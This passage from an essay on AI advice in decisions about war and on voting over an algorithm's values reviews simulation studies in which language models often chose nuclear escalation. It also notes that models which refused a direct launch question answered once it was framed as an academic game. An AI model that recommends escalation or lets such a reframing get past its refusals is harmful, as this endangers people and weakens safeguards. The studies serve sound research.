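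The argument about evidence could also favour restraint. A recorded forecast of a 3 per cent chance of attack would make an unnecessary strike harder to defend afterwards. Whether forecasts restrain leaders may depend on who controls what the systems are asked and which answers are passed on. An aide who can ask five systems, or ask one system in five wordings, and report only the most alarming answer can easily find a justification for war.

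### Speed and human error

Renic opposes relying on machines but fairly sets out the case for using AI, which starts from the poor record of human leaders. Governments have repeatedly overestimated their chances of victory and underestimated their losses. They have also gone to war out of revenge, fear and frustration. Experts can also underestimate a country's chances, as when Russian and Western analysts widely expected Ukraine to collapse quickly in 2022. A program isn't motivated by revenge or a wish to impress colleagues, though it can reproduce the biases in its data.

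In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) accept that machine learning could make decisions about force more accurate but could also cause harm. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, in their brief in Erskine's report, are more hopeful. They argue that AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis see that the other side may be acting from fear, and that their own actions may have caused that fear. They illustrate this with thought experiments about the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Able Archer incident. They think software can serve only as an aid, because leaders build trust by dealing with each other directly.

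During the Cuban missile crisis, the commanders of a Soviet submarine had to decide whether to fire a nuclear torpedo in self-defence, and the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused his consent. People often cite his refusal as an argument for keeping humans in control. He refused because he believed the Americans weren't attacking, which is a factual judgment, and a good sensor might have shown his exhausted colleagues the same thing. The crew needed accurate information and someone with the authority to say no, and software can supply only the information.

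Filler (2026) makes the moral version of this case in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*. If AI could reasonably be expected to reduce harm to civilians, a commander who refuses to use it may also be doing wrong. This is a good reply to anyone who would ban AI from the war room altogether. The argument supports using AI to predict what would happen, but Filler still wants the humans who decide on force to bear the moral burden.

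The argument from speed is that hypersonic weapons and cyber-attacks may leave no time for a human decision. It is strongest for defences that only stop an incoming weapon. Firing at an empty sky does little harm, so *F* is tiny. With *F* at 0.01 and *M* at 9, the threshold is about 0.001, and it makes sense to let a machine respond to even a slight chance of attack. If the object might be an airliner, *F* is much larger. The argument is weaker still for retaliation. A state whose forces can survive a first strike has time to find out what happened, so it would do better to protect those forces than to automate its response.

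Laws that guarantee people time to think may not give them enough. ARI recommends that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with exceptions for defences that must act faster. Five seconds might be long enough for an operator to notice that a target is an ambulance, but it is too short for anyone to judge whether a war would be proportionate.

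Deeks proposes that states should replace people with machines only if the machines are more accurate, because an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. Just Security's *The Path to War Is Paved with Obscure Intentions* similarly suggests that a state might retaliate mainly to punish a rival for letting a machine make a lethal decision. So even a system that makes half as many mistakes as people could cause more wars, if each mistake is more than twice as likely to bring retaliation. Researchers can't measure any of these rates in real wars, which is one reason they test machine advice in simulated conflicts.

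### What states have promised

States have come closest to agreement on nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States pledged in 2022 to maintain human control of nuclear decisions. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that calls for human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. China did not sign it, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*.

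Two months later, President Biden and President Xi agreed on a similar principle at a meeting in Lima. The White House said both leaders affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's official summary echoed this, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports. According to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the agreement didn't arise from concern that either country was about to give AI control of its weapons. The agreement therefore ruled out something neither government was known to be planning, but it could still be useful if a frightened government ever considered an automatic launch system.

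Human control is also a weak guarantee if the human has little information beyond a machine's assessment. A president with sole authority to launch could satisfy all these pledges by approving a recommendation he has no time to check. US policy as written is broader, since it promises a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. Erskine and Miller doubt that any one person could understand or oversee all the systems involved.

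States have promised much less about wars in general. The international talks have concentrated on weapons, and Erskine and Miller describe the decision to start a war as a regulatory blind spot. UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, is a partial exception. It asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, and his report followed in June 2025. The Australian National University submitted the findings of Erskine's project. The resolution invites governments to discuss the subject, but this part of it doesn't commit them to keeping humans in charge.

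China and the United States took up the issue again in 2026. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, but no pledge about the use of force. But the headline of Stan's (2026) article on the Chinese account of the talks includes the phrase *‘Always under human control’*.

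A broader understanding followed in November, at least according to Washington. After returning from President Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. On the day of the meeting, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) that Trump had rejected global AI regulation.

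Bessent's wording leaves the scope of the agreement unclear. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then saying that AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions". On the narrower reading, an underwater drone could still fire on its own, because a single shot between two unmanned vessels isn't a major action unless the other side responds. He also spoke only of humans being "involved", which would include an officer who presses a button when the screen turns red. The person who set the threshold for that warning had more influence over whether there would be a war.

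## Experiments on machine advice in simulated conflicts

Some researchers study machine advice about war by having language models play national leaders over many turns of an invented crisis. Others simply ask a model what a state should do. Both methods measure how readily a model recommends force, but it is harder to tell whether that readiness comes from the model or from the design of the test.

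### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the crisis, forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 actions described in words, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

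In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side chose a limited nuclear strike or an action higher on Payne's scale. In the exception, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Payne reports the result as tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, which may overstate it, because two of the actions above a limited strike are only threats to destroy cities. Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, and no model chose any of them.

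Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher. Payne reports this, but *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, says he glosses over it in places. The criticism is fair, because he writes at one point that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach all-out war, even though the model never chose it.

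GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it lost to every other model and launched nuclear strikes in only 17 per cent of games. In games with a deadline, where the side holding more territory at a fixed turn won, it launched nuclear strikes every time and won six of eight.

### Two benchmarks of foreign-policy advice

Twenty-one games are too few to measure small differences. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has instead asked models thousands of separate multiple-choice questions. It did this with Scale AI, one of the companies that market models for military planning.

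In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one scenario, a state that has renounced a border treaty can either accept the old border or send troops to occupy the disputed land. The researchers varied the countries to produce 66,473 questions. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to avoid force, while Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended it most. The larger version of Llama 3.1 was markedly more restrained, so a government could change the advice it receives just by switching to a different size of the same model.

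The advice also depended on which country was asking. When the only options were force or no force, three models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. Adding a moderate option made every model less likely to recommend a high level of intervention.

The second benchmark, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tests eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 nuclear policy scenarios. Changing the countries and adding sentences turned these into 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

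The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended only threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, a very different result from Payne's. Gemini recommended it most often, at 1.9 per cent, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

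The models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This is roughly the reverse of the 2025 result, in which America was among the countries most often advised to use force. Because the two benchmarks used different models and different options, the contrast isn't evidence that advice to America has changed over time. It does show that a finding about how a model's advice differs between countries may not carry over from one kind of question to another. Some of the differences between countries may be appropriate, since Pakistan's real policy threatens early nuclear use and China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. In a sample of answers given to China, a quarter cited that promise.

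A model that showed restraint in one area didn't always show it in another. Claude never recommended nuclear use in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. This may be partly because the models could only choose whether or not to cooperate. When the researchers reran a few arms-control questions with "None of the above" as an option, models chose it 14 times out of 24 and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

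### Weights that no government chose

A recommendation to threaten a rival implies a view about how bad a failed threat would be. Let *q* be the probability that the rival backs down, *G* the gain if it does and *L* the loss if it doesn't. A threat is worthwhile when *qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*, or equivalently when *L*/*G* < *q*/(1 − *q*).

In Payne's games, opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. A leader who knew this and still made a nuclear threat would be treating the loss from failure as less than a third of the gain from success. Few governments would knowingly say that winning a border dispute matters more than three times as much as avoiding a further step towards nuclear war. If a model's advice contains such a ratio, no minister or parliament chose it, and the model's developers probably didn't either, at least not as a policy on nuclear threats.

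Models also differ in how readily they recommend intervention. In the 2025 benchmark, GPT-4o recommended staying out in 28.6 per cent of the scenarios with three options, while both Llama models and Qwen2 recommended the highest level of involvement about half the time or more. A foreign ministry that switched models could therefore change its attitude to intervention without anyone having debated it. However, the benchmark counts disaster relief as well as sending troops as intervention, so a high score may come more from recommending aid than from recommending war.

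A choice alone doesn't reveal how a model weighs success against failure, because the model may have misjudged the facts. A leader who thought the rival would back down 80 per cent of the time could reasonably make the same threat while treating failure as almost four times as bad as success is good. Payne's games help somewhat because he recorded the models' forecasts. GPT-5.2's forecasts tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression, and Gemini's overestimated it. Claude's had almost no bias, yet it launched nuclear strikes in 86 per cent of its games, more than either of the others, so its escalation is the hardest to explain as a factual mistake.

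### The game, the training text or the prompt?

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that had chosen the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities gained much less territory until one side had launched a nuclear strike. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths didn't affect who won. Some of the briefings also encouraged escalation. One told both leaders that whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation". If a model never makes concessions under these rules, that may simply be a strategy for winning.

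*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) gives a reason to take this explanation seriously. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players manage a border crisis between two nuclear states. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. They found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they accept that they can't tell which difference from Payne's design kept the games peaceful before that instruction.

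A few months earlier, in Payne's *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models had chosen "escalate" only once in more than 700 decisions about three geopolitical scenarios. He concluded that early warnings about escalation were "overly simplistic". Those warnings came largely from a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, which *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises. In that experiment, five models played eight countries through a 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions, and all five were prone to sudden escalation.

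*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) suggests that a simulation's level of abstraction can also influence how much moral judgment it calls for. A description of lost points of "territory" gives a model less reason to consider burned civilians than a description of a particular town.

The rules can't fully explain the models' behavior, because models behaved differently under the same rules. In the nuclear benchmark, one model chose nuclear options almost three times as often as another when given identical questions, so the difference must come from the models.

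Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the text that models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, while much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the training text. It is also compatible with the idea that models carry weights no government chose. It would explain where those weights came from, but it wouldn't give a ministry any better reason to adopt them.

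Prompt wording affects some models more than others. In the nuclear benchmark, telling models that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points. The rates for GPT-5.2 and GLM rose by about four points each, and those for the other five models didn't change significantly. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same history of a fictional conflict and varied only the language. According to the nuclear benchmark paper, some of these models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine answered when the question was presented as a move in an academic game, which makes such refusals a weak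 safeguard.

Models also often answered the same prompt differently. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers to a prompt matched only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this for 42 per cent of prompts. Such variation makes it hard to attribute a settled view of nuclear risk to a model. Gemini was far more consistent, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

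The weights therefore depend on the instructions, goal and list of options as well as the model. This makes the problem easier to fix in one respect, because a government can control its own instructions and options. But an official who writes "resolve the dispute on our terms" into a system's prompt may be making a decision about war without realising it.

### Soldiers who see machine labels

Machine advice affects a conflict only if people act on it, and there is much less evidence on whether they do. In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, Johnson (2026) warns that decision-support systems could undermine commanders' moral agency through automation bias and over-reliance. He recommends mandatory ways to override a system and training in when to trust it. His argument is conceptual, and he doesn't measure how often commanders defer to these systems.

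*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports an experiment for the Australian Army Research Centre. Trainee officers played a gunner protecting colleagues from 500 metres away. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which someone appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone. The trainees could shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had a correct label of the kind that image-recognition software produces, some had an incorrect one and some had none.

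In the first round, 54 trainees made the right decision 77.6 per cent of the time, and the labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the weapons were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees. Accuracy fell to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still made no significant difference.

This is weak evidence that soldiers resist automation bias. Across the full set of clips, incorrect labels were as common as correct ones, so ignoring them was sensible. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. People are more likely to become complacent with a tool that is nearly always right. The trainees also had plenty of time, and the blurred round was too small to rule out important effects. In one comparison from that round, trainees had an estimated 87 per cent chance of deciding correctly with an incorrect label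 and 70 per cent with no label, and even that gap wasn't statistically significant.

The labels also failed to prevent the most serious error, shooting an unarmed person. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated how often trainees decided correctly when a person in military clothing had an incorrect label. In clear footage, the estimate was 94 per cent if the person held a rifle but only 32 per cent if the person held a camera. In blurred footage, the estimate for the camera fell to 20 per cent. Most trainees in that situation would therefore have shot the person holding the camera, although the researchers describe the trainees as hesitant to fire. The researchers attribute the errors to the camera's unusual shape. Trainees were also highly confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones.

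The experiment reveals little about moral judgment because the rules already specified when shooting was allowed, and the labels only gave information about what someone was holding. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues discuss the moral risks that operators may use a machine to ease their guilt and that they may lose the skill of moral reasoning through lack of practice. The researchers say that testing the first risk would need higher stakes, and a session of about 20 minutes couldn't test the second.

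A leader who receives advice about a war also has less to check it against than a gunner does. The trainees could compare the label with what they saw, but a president who reads that a rival will probably back down has nothing similar to look at, and may not discover the system's first mistake until it is too late to learn from it. Leaders might therefore rely on software more than the trainees did, but these experiments can't confirm that.

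### What the games can predict

Neither benchmark compares models with people. The paper on the nuclear benchmark cites a simulated US-China conflict, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. But experts in a game don't face real consequences either, and League and Dawson note that games encourage players to act when real leaders might wait. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so the games can't be checked against a real case. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how humans would behave in a crisis.

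A model may behave differently in a real crisis than in a simulation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened, which suggests that the model was repeating history instead of responding to the game. A deployed system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change its advice. The escalation rates in these studies are therefore poor forecasts of what a defence ministry would see. The finding that advice can change with the goal, the options or a second attempt is more likely to hold in practice, because it appears in several quite different study designs.

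To find out where escalation comes from, League and Dawson propose running one fixed version of a model through one scenario while separately varying two things: whether the players choose moves from a list or describe their own, and whether they receive a goal or set their own. They estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. The experiment would help separate the game's effects from the model's, but it wouldn't establish whether the model's values suit a particular government. For that, Jensen and colleagues recommended in 2025 that each institution test models against its own standards, such as an air force's doctrine.

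Doctrine rarely specifies how much one kind of harm counts against another, so a government would need to ask its own decision-makers. It could give them and the system the same scenarios, with fixed facts, including how many people would die under each option. It would then gradually raise the probability of an attack and record the point at which the decision-makers and the system each switched from waiting to striking. Because they would all have the same forecasts, switching at different points would mostly reflect a difference in values.

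Suppose officials typically switch at 40 per cent and the system at 15 per cent. By the rule for striking first, the officials treat a needless strike as about two-thirds as bad as failing to stop a real attack (0.4/0.6), and the system treats it as less than a fifth as bad (0.15/0.85). The government would then know how much readier the system is to strike than its own officials.

The test would have to use the system as the government intends to deploy it, with repeated runs, different wordings and options in random order. If the switching point moved from 15 to 60 per cent when somebody rephrased the question, the system would have no stable values to match. Another experiment could randomly assign officials to decide with the system's advice, with advice based on different weights, or with no advice. That would measure whether the advice changes their decisions, which the studies of models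 cannot show.

The government would also have to decide whose answers count as its own. Ministers, generals and members of parliament might change their answers at quite different points, and a system that matched the generals' answers could recommend war far more readily than voters would.

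## Letting people vote on an algorithm's values

A defence ministry that wanted software to reflect its values would have to decide whose answers to learn from. A food charity in Pittsburgh faced a smaller version of that problem, and let staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations shape its algorithm together. Choosing the weights by learning from the people an algorithm affects is partly a technical job of asking people, fitting a model and counting the votes. What a particular person prefers is a factual question, and researchers can test a model of her preferences on choices that weren't used to build it. But somebody still has to decide whom to ask, what to ask about and how to combine the answers.

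### A food charity's algorithm

The charity, 412 Food Rescue, matches surplus food from shops and other donors with recipients such as food pantries and shelters, and volunteers deliver it. Its staff dispatchers chose where each donation went, and on a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. They often chose whatever was convenient, so 20 per cent of the recipient organisations got 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted to send more food where need was greatest, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so this could mean longer drives.

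*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year spent designing an algorithm with 23 participants: three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. The algorithm compared organisations on eight factors: travel time, number of clients, local poverty, local income, access to fresh food, how recently and how often each had received a donation, and the type of food.

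Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organisations should get a donation. A program then weighted the eight factors to match that person's choices as closely as possible. Participants could also write their own scoring rule by assigning points to each factor. The 15 who completed every session saw both models, including the cases where the two disagreed, and chose one to represent them. Ten chose the model learned from their answers, and five chose the rule they had written.

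One man kept his own rule even though it predicted only 76 per cent of his answers to new questions, while the learned model predicted 90 per cent. He distrusted his case-by-case answers and thought policy should follow from principles. Researchers who chose between the two on accuracy alone would have overruled him.

The method also affected what people seemed to value. One member of staff thought about daily operations and favoured short journeys when she compared organisations, but she favoured poorer areas when she wrote a rule. She eventually chose the model learned from her comparisons as more realistic. A charity that had used only written rules would have recorded different values for her.

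### Counting the models' votes

When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations. The system combines the rankings with the Borda count, which gives an organisation one point for every other organisation ranked below it. Suppose five models rank three pantries. Three models rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A.

| Pantry | Points from the three models | Points from the two models | Total |
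|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 |
| C | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

B wins because nobody ranks it last. A dispatcher sees the top 12 organisations, with an explanation of how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The median organisation would have received four donations in five months instead of two, and the half of organisations that received the least would have had about 20 per cent of all donations instead of 5. The median poverty rate in the areas receiving food would have risen from 18.3 to 21.6 per cent, and the median journey would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

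We can't infer much about the participants' values from the more even distribution, since choosing organisations at random spread donations even more evenly. The increase for poorer areas is better evidence, because random choice wouldn't favour them. But the test compared the algorithm with overworked dispatchers, not with an algorithm that used only the staff's weights, which might have done just as well. Fairness is therefore a stronger reason to include everyone else than these results are.

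Participants said that being included made the algorithm fairer and increased their trust in it. One volunteer, however, trusted the charity less after seeing that staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, which mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair because people had built it collectively.

### Kidneys and tie-breaking

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gave public judgments a narrower role. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them trade donors. An algorithm looks for the set of trades that gives the most patients a kidney. Sometimes several sets would help the same number of patients. For example, if one patient-donor pair can swap with either of two others, the patient in the pair that isn't chosen goes without a kidney.

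The researchers first asked 100 people which patient characteristics such a policy should and should not consider. They kept the three most popular and wrote two descriptions for each: aged 30 or 70, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission. Combining these gave eight types of patient. Another 289 people then chose who should get a kidney in each of the 28 possible pairs.

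A standard statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turned the answers into a score *p* for each type. It estimates the probability that someone chooses type *i* over type *j* as

*pᵢ* / (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*).

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. The model therefore predicts that people would choose the healthy patient about 81 per cent of the time.

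Reading those scores as the value of saving each patient would be a serious mistake. Four patients with cancer in remission would add up to only 0.944, so an algorithm that maximised the total score would pass over all four to save one healthy patient. Freedman and colleagues point out that they never asked survey respondents to compare different numbers of patients, so they used the scores only to break ties between equally large sets. That limit was sensible, but it was also a value judgment that the respondents didn't make.

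Even as tie-breakers, the scores had a large effect on which patients were matched. In simulations, the algorithm matched about 62 per cent of pairs with or without the scores, but with them it matched the most popular type of patient nearly twice as often as the least popular, a 70-year-old with cancer in remission who had drunk heavily. Almost all of the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Changing the scores made little difference as long as the order stayed the same, so in this system small errors in the weights matter much less than ranking two types in the wrong order. The researchers call the work a proof of concept and don't recommend using these weights on real patients.

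### Answers that change

Both projects assume that people have fairly stable preferences for a model to learn. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They asked people about pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and repeated some of the pairs. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, answers to easy questions were more than 99 per cent stable. On three controversial questions, people departed from their usual answer about 12 to 14 per cent of the time. Only five people answered every repeated question the same way each time.

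The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, not much more than the 73 per cent for models of different people. Some of that disagreement comes from fitting models to limited data, since models of an invented respondent who always followed one rule agreed on only 89 per cent. The remaining gap suggests that people judge somewhat differently from day to day.

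People don't seem to have changed their answers out of carelessness. They took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and they were least consistent when their own weights scored the two patients about equally. Some may have been indifferent, and others may have faced what Ruth Chang calls a hard choice. Either way, a survey that forces an answer records a preference that may not exist. Asking again on another day would at least reveal the problem, and seems worth the effort before using the answers to allocate kidneys.

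### Reasons that a weight leaves out

Even when people answer consistently, a model fitted to their answers can misrepresent their reasons. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. Ten used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum does not capture. Several thought that time on the waiting list mattered only once a patient approached five years, because they had learned that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. A model with a constant weight per year would count the first year as much as the fifth.

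People also counted the same fact for different reasons. Some held past drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they thought the patient was to blame. Both groups might choose the same patients in a survey, so a model would learn the same weight for drinking from each. But if doctors found that former drinkers looked after their kidneys as well as anyone else, only the first group would have reason to drop the factor. A model that has learned only the weight can't be used to work out which people should change their minds.

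Twenty interviews are enough to show that each kind of reasoning exists, but not how common it is. Four participants changed an opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments. Thirteen thought AI could be useful for these decisions, but 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight.

Some values can't appear in a single comparison. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of someone who wants a rule not to harm protected groups disproportionately. The right decision in one case then depends on what the rule does in all the others. Or suppose a woman would narrowly favour giving a kidney to the 30-year-old in each of 100 choices between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old, but thinks older patients should get a fair share of the kidneys overall. A model that copies her answers gives older patients none. Asking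 her 1,000 more questions of the same kind wouldn't help, because none of them would be about how the kidneys are shared overall.

The food charity's algorithm partly avoided this problem, because two of its factors recorded what an organisation had already received. Flanigan and Si suggest also asking people directly about their priorities for the whole rule. They would let people answer "I can't decide", for example when saving 1,000 strangers means letting their own mother die. In their simulations, such answers often helped a program learn preferences from fewer questions. This still needs testing on large numbers of real people, who might say "I can't decide" just to avoid an unpleasant question.

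### What the vote can't settle

Before anyone voted, the organisers of both projects had made several value judgments about the vote itself.

| Choice | Food charity | Kidney experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | 23 volunteers from four groups | 289 paid online workers |
| Which features count | Eight, from earlier interviews and available data | Three, from a survey of 100 people |
| How votes combine | Borda count, with more weight for some groups | One score for each type of patient |
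| What the vote can't override | The dispatcher's final choice | The largest possible number of transplants |

The people who received the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for recipients, who generally knew little about how it worked, so staff at pantries and shelters represented them. Reaching recipients would have been hard, but people don't need to know how deliveries work to have a view on whether the poorest areas should come first. All but one of the participants were white. The researchers planned to recruit more widely and include recipients in a later version.

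Participants decided that votes should carry different weights. On average, they gave staff 46 per cent of the total, recipient organisations 24 per cent, volunteers 19 per cent and donors 11 per cent. Once each group's share was divided among its members, an employee had about five times as much say as someone from a recipient organisation. Staff know most about the whole operation, but that is a better reason to trust their predictions, such as whether a driver will accept a long journey, than to give their values extra weight.

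The choice of features is just as important, because a survey can't measure support for something it leaves out. Age was the most popular characteristic in the kidney survey, but the researchers had used it as an example in their question. Having dependants came fourth and didn't make the final list, although several of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees thought it important. Criminal record came fifth, with nine people for using it and four against. That met the researchers' requirement that more people favour a characteristic than oppose it, but they kept only the top three.

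The voting rule can change the result even when the votes stay the same. In the example of the three pantries, B wins the Borda count by 7 to 6, but if each model voted only for its first choice, A would win by three votes to two. Both rules are reasonable, since a majority ranks A first and B is acceptable to everyone. Removing an option can also change the result, even if that option would not have won. If C closes early and drops out, the Borda count gives A three points and B two, so A wins.

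Finally, a vote needs limits if a majority keeps outvoting the same people. A 70-year-old former drinker may lose every tie in a kidney exchange. The exchange could guarantee each group a minimum chance of a match, or forbid the use of some characteristics regardless of public opinion. Lee and colleagues suggest restricting votes to what "public reason" allows, meaning principles that everyone could accept, but they don't settle who would decide what it allows. In San Francisco, an elected board made that decision for school priorities, and residents could vote its members out. People affected by a charity's or a hospital's algorithm usually have no such power.

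### Can a majority be wrong?

Even a perfect survey measures only what people value, which may differ from what is right. In the kidney experiment, participants generally held heavy drinking against patients more than skin cancer in remission. If blame is a bad reason to deny someone a kidney, surveying more people would only measure the public's mistake more precisely.

*Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) distinguishes three ways for a system to handle moral disagreement. A moral solution applies a theory or set of principles, largely ignoring who disagrees with whom. A compromise solution seeks an outcome that is fair given everyone's views, as voting does. An epistemic solution treats people's views as evidence of the moral truth, much as someone might treat two friends' conflicting beliefs as evidence of whether a cinema is open.

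Compromise and epistemic solutions can recommend different things. Suppose 60 per cent of people think heavy drinking should count against a patient, and 40 per cent think that counting it would be a grave injustice. A majority vote would count it. An epistemic system might instead assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the two views and compare the expected wrong of each choice. If wrongly penalising drinkers is three times as bad as wrongly ignoring their drinking, the expected wrong is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for penalising them and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for ignoring it, so the system would ignore the drinking.

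But somebody has to supply the "three times" figure, and people may disagree about that as well. The calculation also assumes that a moral view is more likely to be true the more people hold it. Robinson notes that if finding the right moral theory is like finding the right theory of physics, a vote would produce an inaccurate "folk morality", just as a vote on physics would produce a folk physics. The 2026 dispute over superhuman AI is partly about whether a much better judge would make the vote unnecessary.

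The usual reply is that a fair procedure matters because people disagree. Even if a charity's director imposed the correct weights, volunteers who reasonably disagreed could object that they had no say, and some might stop driving. A vote gives them a reason to accept a result they think is wrong. Robinson accepts that this is a good reason to seek compromise. But he points out that no voting method guarantees acceptance, and that an epistemic system could also give everyone an equal say.

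The reply justifies voting in many cases, but it shows only that the outcome is legitimate, and only if the procedure is fair. Robinson assumes, for simplicity, that everyone affected is known and counts equally, and the food charity met neither condition. Failing to meet them matters less when an error sends bread to the second-neediest pantry than when it deprives someone of a kidney. Robinson argues that the choice between the three solutions is best framed in terms of moral risk, and on that approach a hospital should be much slower than a food charity to let a survey decide.

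Robinson also warns that people may reasonably object if a system predicts what a fair process would have decided instead of letting them take part. The food charity's algorithm comes close to this, because models vote on people's behalf about donations they never hear of. Fifteen participants had at least inspected their models and chosen the one they preferred, but the algorithm also counted votes from the models of the other eight, who left before that stage.

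## The 2026 dispute over giving authority to superhuman AI

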